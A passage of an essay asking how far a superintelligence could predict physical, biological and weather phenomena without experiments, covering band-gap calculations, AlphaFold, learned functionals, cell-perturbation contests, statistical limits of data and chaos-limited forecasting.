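Electrons in a solid can have only certain energies. In a semiconductor or an insulator, the band gap is the forbidden range between the highest energies that electrons normally fill and the lowest empty ones. The gap determines what light a solar cell absorbs and what colour an LED emits. An LED with a gap of 2.7 electronvolts (eV) is blue and one with a gap of 2.3 eV is green, so an error of 0.4 eV in a predicted gap can give the wrong colour.

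Some sceptics ask whether a superintelligence without a laboratory could predict the band gap of an unfamiliar material to within 1 per cent from its composition and crystal structure.

The simplest functional, the local density approximation (LDA), treats the electrons around each point as part of a uniform cloud. It underestimates band gaps by about half, and for scandium nitride, a semiconductor, it predicts no gap at all. A more accurate family of methods, called GW, starts from a DFT calculation and corrects each electron's energy for the response of the surrounding electrons. *Many-body perturbation theory vs. density functional theory* (Großmann, Thieme and colleagues, 2025) compares several of these methods with measured gaps. Across the 94 materials with results from every method, the average error was 0.82 eV for HSE06, a widely used hybrid functional, and 0.58 eV for mBJ, a functional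 designed for band gaps that needs less computation. The average error was 0.46 eV for the simplest version of GW and 0.30 eV for the most elaborate.

The most elaborate version needs too much computing time for most materials. Großmann and colleagues could try it only on crystals with at most six atoms in the repeating unit, and even then only 101 of 171 calculations converged. The whole project took several million processor hours. The computing time for GW grows as the fourth power of the system's size. Suppose, for example, that a DFT calculation on 100 electrons takes one minute and a GW calculation takes 100 times as long.

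| Electrons | DFT (cost grows as *N*³) | GW (cost grows as *N*⁴) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 minute | 100 minutes |
| 1,000 | 17 hours | 2 years |
| 10,000 | 2 years | 19,000 years |

Both costs are polynomial, so complexity theorists would count both methods as fast.

The best results can also be accurate partly because errors cancel. For diamond, the most elaborate GW method gives a band gap of 5.64 eV, close to the measured 5.5 eV. But it leaves out the vibration of the atoms, which lowers the gap by about 0.4 eV, and another error of similar size happens to offset this omission. A calculation that solved Schrödinger's equation exactly for the electrons while holding the atoms still would therefore overestimate the gap by about 7 per cent.

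The sceptics conclude that knowing the laws of physics is very different from being able to use them. No existing method can calculate a band gap with guaranteed accuracy of 1 per cent, and many other properties are harder to calculate. If a superintelligence's plan depended on a long series of such predictions, and it had no chance to test any of them, one bad approximation could ruin the plan. A real piece of silicon also contains impurities that no calculation can reveal, so somebody would have to measure it anyway.

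This argument is sound for present methods but is weak evidence about future ones. Critics reply that human theorists are unlikely to have already found the best possible approximations. Physicists would hardly expect to still be using GW in a hundred years, and someone interested in one kind of material could probably devise a method that suits it better than a general one. A superintelligence also wouldn't need 1 per cent accuracy to choose promising materials better than people do.

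Calculation is already good enough to correct some experiments. One group had reported a band gap of 5.5 eV for beryllium selenide, whereas a GW calculation gave 3.98 eV. Großmann and colleagues argue that the group had measured a different energy difference in the same crystal, and a later X-ray experiment found a gap of about 3.8 eV.

### Why protein folding turned out to be easier

The critics' best example is protein structure prediction. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Predicting the shape from the sequence was an open problem for about fifty years, and there were good theoretical reasons to think it would remain unsolved.

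A simple model of protein folding treats the protein as a string of beads on a grid. Some beads avoid water, and the best fold puts the most pairs of these beads next to each other. In 1998 two teams proved that finding the best fold is NP-hard, one team for flat grids and the other for three-dimensional ones. Some people took results like these to mean that even a superintelligence would need impossibly large computers to predict how proteins fold.

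In 2020 Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 entered a contest to predict proteins' structures from their sequences, using proteins whose structures had been measured but not yet published. Its typical error in the position of a protein's backbone was just under 1 ångström (a ten-billionth of a metre), less than the width of a carbon atom. The next best entry's typical error was 2.8 ångströms.

The theorem is still true, but it covers every string of beads, including strings that no organism has ever made. Natural proteins are an unusual selection because most have to fold reliably within seconds or minutes inside a cell, and evolution tends to eliminate sequences that can't. The proteins biologists want to know about therefore mostly lack whatever makes the worst strings hard.

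AlphaFold didn't have to work out protein folds from physics, because its developers trained it on measured structures from the Protein Data Bank. This public archive began with seven structures in 1971 and held about 170,000 by 2020. At a commonly used estimate of $100,000 per structure, the measurements would have cost about $17 billion. AlphaFold also compares a protein's sequence with those of related proteins in other species. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one often occurs with a compensating mutation in the other, so pairs that change together are probably close to each other. The predictions are much worse when there are fewer than about 30 related sequences to compare.

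Stephen Wolfram argues more generally in *Can AI Solve Science?* that for many systems there is no quicker way to find out what they will do than to simulate every step, even if we know the rules exactly. But he thinks every such system has "pockets" in which a shortcut works. In one experiment he trained a neural network on 32 million examples of a cellular automaton, a row of cells that change colour according to a fixed rule. The network predicted the simple patterns correctly and got the complicated ones only roughly right. His general principle is unproven, but natural proteins look like a large pocket in which shortcuts work.

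AlphaFold's success is weak evidence that a superintelligence could do without laboratories, because biologists had already spent five decades doing the experiments.

Many properties of proteins remain hard to predict. When DeepMind applied AlphaFold 2 to nearly all human proteins in 2021, it produced confident predictions of position for only 58 per cent of the amino acids. Many of the others belong to stretches that have no fixed shape. AlphaFold 2 usually gives a single structure even for proteins that switch between several, and it does not reliably predict the effect of a single mutation. Thomas Terwilliger and colleagues compared its predictions with X-ray measurements and found a typical difference of 1.0 ångström, compared with 0.6 ångström between two measured structures of the same protein in different crystals.

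Drug designers also need to know how strongly a molecule will bind to a protein, and newer systems try to predict this. According to its developers, Boltz-2, released in 2025, comes close to the accuracy of the best physical simulations on some tests and is about 1,000 times faster. Even when a prediction is correct, doctors still need clinical trials to learn whether the drug helps patients.

### Learning from calculations instead of experiments

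AlphaFold needed measured structures, but chemists can also train a fast method on the results of a slower, more accurate one. Luise and colleagues trained Skala, Microsoft's neural-network exchange–correlation functional, on about 400,000 energy differences. Nearly all of these were calculated for small molecules, using accurate methods that are far too slow for large ones. If this approach works, a reasoner with enough computing power could improve its chemical predictions without a laboratory.

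Skala's weighted average error on the 55 sets of problems is 2.80 kcal/mol, compared with 3.23 for the best hybrid listed, even though the computation it needs grows only as the cube of the system's size. It was the most accurate of the eight functionals on 32 of the sets. On a separate test of the energy needed to break each of 200 small molecules into atoms, its average error was 1.23 kcal/mol. For the 183 molecules whose electrons the training methods can describe well, the error was 0.92 kcal/mol, which meets the chemists' target. Skala became more accurate as the team added more varied training data.

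In *Native implementation of the machine-learned Skala exchange–correlation functional in CP2K* (2026), Pototschnig, Pöschel and colleagues then tested Skala on solids, using a simulation program that can handle crystals. Skala's training data had included no solids. On 15 materials, they obtained the following average errors in the band gap.

| Functional | Average error in the band gap |
|---|---|
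| LDA | 1.41 eV |
| PBE, a standard functional for solids | 1.18 eV |
| HSE, a more expensive hybrid | 0.44 eV |
| Skala | 0.43 eV |

These results support the critics. After sixty years of work on functionals by hand, there was still enough room for improvement that a learned one could match a good hybrid on a kind of material it had never seen, with computation that grows more slowly as the system gets larger. But an error of 0.43 eV is 8 per cent of diamond's gap and more than a third of silicon's, still far above the sceptics' target of 1 per cent. Skala also placed the atoms too close together in all ten crystals of another test.

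A learned functional can fail outside the chemistry it was trained on. Google DeepMind's DM21, published in 2021, did well on molecules made of light elements. But when other chemists tried it on compounds of transition metals such as iron, about 30 per cent of the calculations failed to converge.

Learned interatomic potentials leave out the electrons and predict the force on each atom from the positions of its neighbours. This is fast enough to follow many thousands of atoms as they move. The training data come mostly from DFT. In 2025 Meta and Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory led the release of Open Molecules 2025, a set of more than 100 million DFT calculations that took about six billion processor hours. A potential trained on such data can be much faster than DFT, but it will generally reproduce DFT's errors.

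### Predicted materials in the laboratory

AI systems have also proposed many new materials. In 2023 Google DeepMind announced 2.2 million new crystal structures from its GNoME system and listed about 380,000 of them as the most stable. *MatterGen* (2023) presents a Microsoft system that generates crystals to meet specified requirements, trained on 607,684 structures that were stable according to DFT calculations. "Stable" here means that a compound's calculated energy is lower than, or about the same as, that of any mixture of other known or predicted compounds with the same atoms. Nobody has made most of these materials, so the reliability of the proposals depends on the accuracy of the calculations.

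In the first large test, in 2023, the team behind A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, reported that it had made 41 new compounds out of 58 attempted. *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions* (Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues, 2026) recounts the dispute that followed. Other chemists re-examined the X-ray data and concluded that none of the 41 was new. In about two thirds of cases, the robot had probably made a known compound in which two elements share positions at random, while the prediction had given each element its own positions. Most of the rest were already in the literature. The A-Lab team later corrected its count to 36 of 57 and explained that "new" had meant new to its own system. A similar objection applies to the compound that Microsoft's researchers made to test MatterGen, because chemists had already made a disordered form of it in 1971.

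Di Gianluca and colleagues ran their own test with a stricter definition of success. They chose 34 compounds that three large databases listed as stable or nearly so, melted the elements together with an electric arc, and examined the products with X-rays. Eight of the 34 formed an ordered structure listed in the databases, and three of those eight had been reported before. By the strictest count, the team made three new compounds, all containing platinum.

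In up to ten of the failures, elements had mixed at random instead of taking the separate positions predicted for them. The databases describe perfectly ordered crystals at absolute zero, but heat favours disorder, and the samples had cooled from a melt. Other samples split into several different compounds. The calculations were also partly at fault, since 14 of the 31 compounds listed in more than one database were stable according to one and unstable according to another. Some of the failed compounds might still form by a gentler method than melting.

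Success rates depend heavily on how chemists choose their targets. Di Gianluca and colleagues describe an earlier study in which a team made 15 of the 16 predicted compounds it attempted, all from a single well-understood chemical family. Another team tried to make 15 sulphides and selenides and made none. At a rate of 8 in 34, or even 3 in 34, predictions can help chemists decide which compounds to attempt, but chemists still have to carry out the synthesis.

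Better filters might raise the success rate without any new theory. Di Gianluca and colleagues checked the compounds with two learned models. One estimates how likely a compound is to be disordered. The other, an interatomic potential called MatterSim, was used to test whether the predicted crystal would hold together when its atoms vibrate. Eleven of the 34 compounds passed both checks and lay below the stability limit in one of the databases. Eight of those eleven formed, and none of the other 23 did. The team found this combination of criteria by looking at the same 34 compounds, so it may do less well on new ones.

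## How much can a better reasoner learn from the same data?

Where calculation is unreliable, a reasoner has to learn from observations, and some observations don't contain enough information to answer a question, however long anyone studies them. Suppose a father holding his baby stands on a bathroom scale, and it reads 85 kg. He might weigh 80 kg and the baby 5, or he 78 and the baby 7. Weighing them together again would not show how the total is divided, but weighing the father alone would.

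### What no analysis can recover

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs, shows why. For two hypotheses A and B:

odds of A against B after seeing the data = odds before × (probability of the data if A is true ÷ probability of the data if B is true)

If both hypotheses give the data the same probability, the fraction is 1 and the odds don't change. That is true for any reasoner.

More often, two hypotheses make slightly different predictions, and the difference can't be distinguished from chance until there are enough data. Suppose 10 per cent of patients with some disease die within a year, and a new drug would reduce this to 8 per cent. Doctors randomly assign patients to two groups, called arms, and give one group the drug and the other a placebo. If the drug does nothing, they want at most a 5 per cent chance of wrongly reporting an effect. If it works, they want an 80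 per cent chance of detecting the effect.

With *n* patients in each arm, chance typically moves the observed difference in death rates by about √((0.10 × 0.90 + 0.08 × 0.92)/*n*), or √(0.1636/*n*). The real difference must be about 2.8 times this size to meet both requirements (1.96 for the 5 per cent plus 0.84 for the 80 per cent). Solving 0.02 = 2.8 × √(0.1636/*n*) gives *n* ≈ 3,200.

This formula divides by the square of the difference, so halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of patients needed. A trial of a drug that reduced deaths from 10 per cent to 9 per cent would need about 13,500 patients in each arm.

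If the only data from a trial are the numbers of deaths in its two arms, a cleverer statistician could hardly improve on the standard test. In 1933 Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved that the best way to choose between two exact hypotheses is to compare how probable each makes the data. No other test with the same rate of false alarms detects a real effect more often. The standard test comes very close to this ideal.

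### Cause and effect

Even unlimited data may leave open what causes what. Imagine a survey that asks a very large number of people about sleep and depression, with these results:

| | Depressed | Not depressed |
|---|---|---|
| Sleeps badly | 40% | 10% |
| Sleeps well | 10% | 40% |

Bad sleep might cause depression. In that case, half of people sleep badly for unrelated reasons, and 80 per cent of them become depressed, compared with 20 per cent of good sleepers. Or depression might cause bad sleep, with the same percentages the other way round. Or something else, such as chronic pain, might cause both. If half of people are in pain, and pain raises the chance of each problem from about 11 per cent to 89 per cent, the table is the same.

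Every possible set of answers has the same probability under all three explanations, so surveying the whole world would not tell them apart, but an intervention can. Suppose doctors have a treatment that makes people sleep well and does nothing else. If bad sleep causes depression, the share of treated people who are depressed should fall from 50 per cent to 20. Under the other two explanations it should stay at 50. By the formula above, a randomised trial with only about 36 people in each arm would usually detect the fall. If the share did not fall, a second trial that treated depression could tell the other two explanations apart.

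Clever analysis can sometimes replace the trial. Parents pass on their gene variants at random, so a variant that affects mood only by disturbing sleep works like a small natural experiment. Researchers can check whether people who inherited it are more often depressed. A superintelligence would probably notice many more such opportunities in existing records than people have. But it would need to know that the variant has no other effect on mood, and it couldn't learn that from the survey.

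### The alien message and the falling apple

These results set an upper limit on what anyone can learn from data but don't show how far below it people are. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, thinks they are very far below it. In his short story *That Alien Message*, on the site Read the Sequences, the average person has an IQ of 140 on our scale. One day the stars begin to brighten or dim, one star each second, always by a factor of 256. People read the changes as a binary message. After a month and a half they have 4,194,304 bits, arranged as a grid of 512 columns and 256 rows with 32 bits in each cell.

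Neighbouring cells are similar, which suggests that the first grid is a picture. After years of work, the leading theory is that it shows objects in five-dimensional space. A second grid arrives ten years later and shows that the objects have moved, and a third shows how their motion is changing. By the time the senders try to teach humanity the word "rock", people have worked out much of the physics of the senders' universe.

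Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein used his data very inefficiently. He claims that an ideal reasoner watching a webcam would have thought of general relativity by the third frame of a falling apple, though "perhaps not the dominant hypothesis". He accepts that there is a limit, because one more bit can't be expected to rule out more than half of the remaining probability. But he says people who cite this limit assume without reason that humans must already be close to it. Ten bits are enough to pick out one possibility in 1,024, and a single photograph contains millions of bits.

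The computational physicist who blogs as titotal replies that most of those bits have nothing to do with gravity. Two apples side by side fall at the same rate and attract each other too weakly for the movement to be visible, so their fall looks like evidence against the idea that masses attract. For two 100-gram apples half a metre apart, the force is billions of times weaker than a light breeze and would move each apple about a billionth of a metre in ten seconds. (Titotal gives a tenth of that distance, but the error doesn't affect the argument.) To measure such a force in the 1790s, Henry Cavendish needed lead balls of about 160 kg, a delicate balance and an enclosure to keep out draughts.

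Many other theories fit the same video. The ground might pull on everything with a constant force, or the camera might be in an accelerating spaceship. Newton's theory, by comparison, needs an unseen object more than 10²⁵ times as heavy as the apple. Titotal shows readers pictures of an apple and some grass, and later reveals that both are computer graphics made without any law of gravity. A reasoner that confidently deduced general relativity from these pictures would have been wrong about the world that produced them.

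Two further points support titotal. Any three positions at three different times fit a parabola exactly, so three frames of a moving point can't test whether its acceleration is constant. General relativity holds that gravity and acceleration have the same effects within a small enough region, so if the theory is true, a webcam in a kitchen is a very poor instrument for telling it apart from the spaceship theory.

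But titotal argues against a stronger claim than Yudkowsky made, since thinking of a theory takes much less evidence than having good reason to believe it. Yudkowsky is persuasive about thinking of theories, because mathematicians had worked out the geometry Einstein needed decades before he used it, and a reasoner that could list all fairly simple laws would include general relativity, perhaps before seeing any apple. The story is weaker evidence about how much can be learned from real data, because Yudkowsky decided that the grids would contain recoverable physics and that later grids would confirm the leading theory.

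Prior knowledge accounts for much of the remaining disagreement. Yudkowsky's ideal is Solomonoff induction, a mathematical scheme that gives every program that could have produced the data an initial weight, which halves with each extra bit of length. If two theories fit the frames equally well and one is ten bits shorter, the scheme favours the shorter one by 1,024 to 1. That preference comes entirely from the rule about length, so the conclusion is only as reliable as the assumption that our world is simple in that sense. No program can carry out the scheme exactly, for much the same reason that no program can always tell whether another will stop.

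A real superintelligence could look up general relativity, as titotal acknowledges. The dispute matters for unanswered questions, where the relevant measurements may not exist.

### Predicting how cells respond

Cell biology has many such questions. A human cell has about 20,000 protein-coding genes, and biologists can turn one down with CRISPR and measure how the activity of all the others changes. There are about 200 million pairs of genes, and each pair may behave differently in each type of cell, so nobody can test them all. Researchers have therefore trained large neural networks on data from millions of cells, hoping to predict the results of experiments not yet done.

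*Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines* (Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders, 2025) compared seven such models with very simple rules. One test used leukaemia cells in which biologists had turned up the activity of 100 genes individually and 124 pairs of genes. The models trained on all the single genes and half the pairs, then predicted the effects of the other half. The simple rule combined the separate effects of the two genes in each pair. If turning up one gene doubles a third gene's activity and turning up another triples it, the rule predicts that turning up both will increase it sixfold. All the models made substantially larger errors than this rule.

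The rule can't predict interactions, where two genes together have an unexpected effect, but none of the models found interactions better than a rule that always predicts no change from an untreated cell. For single genes missing from the training data, none consistently beat either a simple linear model or the average response to the other genes. Wong, Hill and Moccia (2025), in *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness*, also found that a simple method beat the best deep-learning models.

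Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues gave their linear model information learned from earlier gene-perturbation experiments in a different type of cell, and it consistently outperformed all the other models. Adding what other models had learned from huge collections of undisturbed cells helped little. Those collections have the same limitation as the sleep survey, because they show which genes are active together but often not which gene affects which.

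The training data may have contained answers that the seven models failed to find. *The Delta Gap* (2026) tested a method that predicts the effect of a new perturbation by finding a similar one in the training data. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.211 with the measured changes. Always picking the best matches would have raised the correlation to 0.592, so the training data contained much better matches than the method found. But picking them required looking at the measured changes, and a reasoner without those measurements may be unable to identify the best matches.

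The measurements may also leave out part of the answer. Many current techniques detect fewer than half of the RNA molecules in a cell. Cellular Intelligence, a biotechnology company, announced a study of more than 2,000 combinations of models, tasks and noise levels, which found that better measurements may help more than data from more cells for some purposes.

### The Virtual Cell Challenge

The Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, runs an annual contest on this problem. In 2025 it measured how human embryonic stem cells responded when it turned down each of 300 genes. According to *PRiMeFlow* (2026), contestants received the results for 150 genes, used 50 others for practice scores, and had to predict the last 100. Arc Institute's *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up* reports that more than 300 teams made final submissions, and that the models still didn't consistently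 beat naive rules on every measure. Almost every model had a higher average error across all genes than the naive rule.

The winning team, from BioMap Research, combined a neural network with ordinary statistics, such as how often each gene had responded in the training data. Contestants also found they could improve one of the scores by exaggerating every predicted change. Turbine's *How did we get a regression model to the top* (2025) reports that a simple model first described in 1970 briefly ranked first before finishing 15th.

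The 2026 contest was harder. Arc Institute's *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge* (2026) explains that contestants had to predict how certain types of cell would respond to perturbations after seeing only those cells' normal state. The institute chose this task because biologists often can't experiment on the cells they care about most, such as rare cells or diseased ones that don't survive outside the body. Contestants could train their models on any data.

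Illumina won Arc's virtual cell competition in November against about 1,500 competitors. It credits a new algorithm and its Billion Cell Atlas, a collection of gene-perturbation experiments on more than 200 cell lines. Other teams didn't have the same data, so the result can't show how much the algorithm contributed. Illumina also has an interest in crediting data, because it sells DNA-sequencing machines. But according to the headline of DeepTech's *Arc虚拟细胞大赛出结果了，前七名都用真实实验找答案* (2026), the top seven teams all used real experiments to find their answers.

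On 1 December Google DeepMind released CellGemma, which was trained on 564 million cells and then on experiments with 15,905 perturbations. It predicts how a cell's response will differ from the average response, rather than predicting the whole response. MeteoWeb's *CellGemma di Google DeepMind* (2026) reports that in Google DeepMind's own tests the model recovered 49 per cent of the obtainable signal, compared with 33 per cent for the average response and 31 per cent for the best earlier model of similar breadth. If these figures hold up, designers had missed an improvement that didn't depend on a bigger model, since CellGemma is a sixth of the size of its predecessor. We can't tell from these figures whether recovering the remaining 51 per cent would take better reasoning or more experiments.

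Other recent results are mixed. *What Makes a Representation Good for Single-Cell Perturbation Prediction?* (2026) presents a neural network that beats several simple methods. *Harmonised benchmarking of foundation models for single-cell and spatial transcriptomics* (2026) compared many models and found that all of them predicted the changes only modestly well. The results are mixed partly because the ranking depends on the measure of success. *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data* notes that neural networks do better on some newer measures and concludes that "the jury is still out".

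### Simulating a whole cell

Another approach is to build a model of everything a cell does. *PRAXIS-VirtualCell* (2026) gives the example of *Mycoplasma genitalium*, a bacterium with one of the smallest known genomes. In 2012 Jonathan Karr and colleagues published a simulation that included all 525 of its genes. They needed measurements from more than 900 scientific papers to set the model's numbers, such as the rates at which molecules react and break down. A human cell has about forty times as many protein-coding genes, and nobody has measured most of the corresponding rates.

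In August 2026 the company GenBio AI announced AIDO Cell, which it describes as the first system to simulate a human cell at every level from DNA to the whole cell. The company reports that, in an early demonstration, the system reproduced how the drug imatinib acts on leukaemia cells. Biologists already knew how imatinib works, so this is a much easier test than predicting the effect of an unfamiliar drug. David Baker, a Nobel laureate who co-founded the company, said that it had not solved cell biology.

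Most people who build these models say they lack data. Biohub (2026), a research organisation, said in April that an accurate model of the cell would need "orders of magnitude more data" than exist today. Biohub's *International, cross-sector collaboration commits nearly $2 billion to build foundational data* (2026) reports that in October it and its partners committed $1.8 billion in funding, data, computation and new measuring technology. Organisations that collect data have an incentive to call data the bottleneck, but Google DeepMind and Meta, two of the three companies putting $300 million into the project, could have spent their share on computing.

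### Using neglected data

The best reply to this is that a superintelligence could go beyond one dataset by using information that people ignore, combining evidence from different fields and choosing better experiments.

Readers of the newsletter Understanding AI argued about this with its author, Timothy Lee. He wrote that a million fast AI systems could design a rocket very quickly, but somebody would still have to build and test it. A simulation has to leave things out, and only a real test shows whether it left out the right things. One reader replied that engineers get new skyscraper designs right the first time, without letting prototypes collapse, because they already know from earlier tests how steel and concrete behave.

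Engineers can design a skyscraper largely from existing data because a great deal of steel and concrete has already been tested. A superintelligence could probably skip many experiments in fields with similarly thorough records. It would find a new drug's effects harder to predict, because they may depend on parts of the body that nobody has measured.

Neglected data could also shrink the trial of 3,200 patients in each arm. Hospitals have the patients' ages, blood test results and scans. If these explain 20 per cent of the variation in who dies, adjusting for them reduces the number of patients needed by about 20 per cent, to 2,600 in each arm. If a superintelligence found patterns in the scans that explained half of the variation, 1,600 would be enough. The gain depends on how predictable the deaths are, which nobody knows in advance.

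The gene-perturbation contests also show the value of combining sources. The teams that finished second and third in 2025 added only public data to what the organisers supplied. The third-placed team estimated each gene's effect from published results in several other cell lines, giving more weight to the most similar lines.

### Choosing better experiments

A reasoner can also gain a lot by choosing what to measure. Suppose a chemist knows that an enzyme stops working at some temperature between 0 and 100 °C, and each test shows only whether it works at one temperature. Ten evenly spaced tests, all planned in advance, narrow the answer to a range of about 9 degrees. If the chemist instead starts at 50 °C and always tests the middle of the remaining range, ten tests narrow it to about 0.1 degrees. Evenly spaced testing would take about 1,000 tests to reach that precision.

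No reasoner could do better than this without other knowledge about the enzyme, because ten yes-or-no answers can distinguish at most 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possibilities (Yudkowsky's one-bit rule again). If 11 per cent of the tests give the wrong answer at random, Shannon's formula shows that each test provides at most half a bit, so a reliable answer takes about 20 tests or more. A superintelligence would need about a hundredth as many tests as someone who tried every temperature in turn, but no fewer than someone who knew to halve the range.

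The halving method can be slow because each test has to wait for the result of the last. If each test takes a month, ten tests in sequence take ten months, while ten planned in advance can run at the same time and finish in one month.

Most real experiments involve far more choices than one temperature, and nobody knows the best strategy for them, so there is probably more room for improvement. A contest in designing antibodies gives some evidence. In one of its three tasks, which the company Aureka won (Aureka, 2026), the organisers gave every team the same data from the first stage of improving an antibody against the coronavirus. Each team could submit up to ten new designs, which the organisers made and tested. Aureka's best design bound its target about 2,000 times as tightly as the original antibody, and the company says the design also beat the best result found by experiment.

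Aureka's system produced three of the top five designs, which suggests that it used the supplied data better than its rivals did, although the teams may also have trained their systems on different data beforehand. The target is one of the world's most studied proteins, so a lot of experimental knowledge already existed, as it did for AlphaFold, which learned from decades of measured structures.

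CellGemma has also helped researchers choose experiments. Google DeepMind's *CellGemma* says that the model's predictions led academic partners to drugs that made resistant tumour cells vulnerable to CAR T therapy, in which engineered immune cells attack a cancer. These were laboratory tests on cells, and they don't show how many experiments the model saved the researchers.

Automated laboratories let an AI system choose each round of experiments after seeing the results of the last. In February 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that GPT-5 had used such a laboratory to test more than 36,000 mixtures and cut the cost of making a protein outside living cells by 40 per cent.

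## How far ahead can weather, markets and societies be predicted?

Weather can be forecast in detail only so far ahead, however intelligent the forecaster, because the atmosphere is a *chaotic system*, in which small measurement errors grow exponentially. By contrast, a chemist who works out the temperature at which an enzyme fails can rely on the answer for years, because that temperature doesn't change.

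### The forecast horizon

Suppose we measure the starting state of a system with an error of δ, and the error grows at a rate λ, so that after a time *t* it is δe^(λ*t*). The forecast is useful until the error reaches Δ, the most we can tolerate. Setting δe^(λ*T*) equal to Δ gives the forecast horizon:

*T* ≈ (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ)

Better instruments make δ smaller, but the forecast range grows only logarithmically as δ shrinks. If errors double every two days, λ is ln 2/2, or about 0.35 per day. Measurements a million times finer then extend the forecast by ln(1,000,000)/0.35, or about 40 days. A million is about 2²⁰, so the smaller error needs 20 extra doublings, at two days each, to reach the same size.

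*Limits of the Technological Singularity* (2020) gives an even simpler example. A sequence starts at 0.5, and each step squares the last number and subtracts 1.9. The next two numbers are −1.65 and 0.8225, and the sequence never settles into a pattern. If the numbers are positions in metres and each step takes a second, an initial error of one ångström makes the forecast useless after 49 seconds. Measuring a million times more finely extends the forecast to 74 seconds. Measuring down to the Planck length, the smallest meaningful distance in current physics, extends it to about two and a half minutes.

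The paper concludes that superintelligent machines may be only marginally better than people at predicting and planning. That would follow if most useful plans depended on long forecasts of chaotic systems, but the paper doesn't show that they do. It also concedes that a small lead can matter a lot, since a machine that forecasts five seconds further ahead than its rivals could dominate a stock market.

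How far ahead weather can be predicted depends on how fast forecast errors double. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, trace the two-week limit to a 1966 report in which errors doubled every five days in an early computer model. *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026) reports a doubling time of 33 to 37 hours for several AI weather models. At that rate, measurements a million times more precise would extend forecasts by about four weeks.

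### Why the atmosphere may allow less

The formula assumes that errors of every size grow at the same rate. In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued that in the atmosphere small errors grow faster than large ones. He estimated that forecasters could predict individual cumulus clouds about an hour ahead, ordinary weather systems a few days ahead, and the largest patterns a few weeks ahead.

*The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples* (Palmer, 2024) explains how weather forecasts could have a time limit that no amount of computing power can extend. A weather model divides the atmosphere into boxes, about 10 km wide in the best global models, and treats the air in each box as uniform. Suppose such a model gives good forecasts for 7 days, and a bigger computer lets us halve the width of the boxes. The remaining errors are then in smaller swirls of air. If errors grow twice as fast each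 time the width is halved, the first halving adds only 3.5 days and the second adds 1.75. Even after infinitely many halvings, forecasts would be good for only 7 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + …) = 14 days.

If Lorenz was right, a millionfold improvement in measurement would add a few days, not 40. But his argument is unproven, and Palmer wrote that nobody knew whether the Navier–Stokes equations behave this way. That question is related to the Clay problem that OpenAI claims to have settled. Simulations give somewhat longer limits. According to Vonich and Hakim, one study found that cutting the errors in a forecast's starting conditions to a tenth of today's level would extend useful forecasts outside the tropics to about 15 days. Other studies, which assumed a perfect model, reached about 17 days outside the tropics and more than 20 within them.

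### AI weather models

Forecasters traditionally calculate the weather from the equations of physics. AI models instead learn how the atmosphere changes over a period of hours from about 40 years of reconstructed weather. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) states that these models beat the best physical ones on many common measures of accuracy and need far less computation. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, which runs one of the leading physical models, put an AI model into regular service alongside it in February 2025. The centre reported improvements of up to 20 per cent on some measures.

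This success should make us wary of confident claims about the limits of prediction. One earlier estimate was that forecasting from past weather alone would require about 10³⁰ years of records. It assumed that the forecaster would search for a past day closely resembling today and see what happened next. Neural networks don't need such a close match, so the estimate applied only to that method.

AI models are worse at forecasting weather unlike anything in their training data. A 2026 study by Zhongwei Zhang and others, cited by Hassanzadeh and colleagues, found that physical models still forecast record-breaking extremes better than AI models do. These extremes are often the most important weather to forecast.

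The AI models also lack the butterfly effect, Lorenz's name for the way tiny disturbances grow to affect large weather systems. A tiny initial error grows rapidly within a day or two in a physical model, but slowly from the start in most AI models. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026) tested four recent AI models that produce a range of possible forecasts, and found that they also reproduced this rapid early growth poorly. It recommends building more physics into them.

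Hassanzadeh and colleagues think that AI weather models are accurate for the same reason that they lack the butterfly effect. The training data record the weather only coarsely, so the models learn the average effect of small, fast motions without simulating them, and errors in those motions can't spread to the rest of the forecast. Pangu-Weather, an AI model from the Chinese company Huawei, gives some evidence for this. Its four versions step forward by 24, 6, 3 or 1 hours at a time. Run on its own, the 24-hour version gives useful forecasts for 9.3 days. Small errors grow more realistically in the 1-hour version, but its forecasts are useful for only 2 days.

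If that explanation is right, adding more physics could make the forecasts worse. But the small motions still exist in the atmosphere when a model leaves them out, and no model can predict what unmeasured swirls of air will do.

Vonich and Hakim have challenged the two-week limit more directly. They ran GraphCast, a Google DeepMind model, from the standard estimate of the atmosphere at 732 moments in 2020. They compared each forecast with what had happened, adjusted the starting state slightly to reduce the error, and repeated this many times. The adjustments were about as large as the usual errors in such estimates. They cut the ten-day forecast error by 86 per cent on average and by at least 77 per cent in every case. In 61 forecasts adjusted to fit 32 days of weather, useful skill lasted 27.5 days and some skill remained at 33 days.

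They infer that large-scale weather is predictable at least that far ahead, and that small errors may have only a weak effect on large patterns. But they used the later weather to choose the starting state. Because a chaotic model responds strongly to small changes, someone who knows the outcome may be able to find a starting state that leads to it, even if the atmosphere was never in that state. The starting state couldn't simply have stored the answer, though, because it contained only about 1.6 per cent as many numbers as the 32 days of weather it had to reproduce. When they gave the same starting states to Pangu-Weather, the error at four days fell by only 21 per cent, compared with 62 per cent in GraphCast. Some of that difference arose because Pangu-Weather could use only part of the adjusted data, but much of GraphCast's improvement probably came from adjustments that compensated for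 its own faults.

Nobody knows how to find such starting states before the weather happens, so the experiment hasn't yet improved any real forecast. It is still a reason to doubt that two weeks is the limit for predicting large weather patterns.

### Pinball

Heninger and Johnson argue that chaos limits some abilities, however intelligent the reasoner. Better instruments can reduce some errors, but heat and quantum effects leave the state of every particle slightly uncertain, and a chaotic system magnifies that uncertainty until it affects predictions.

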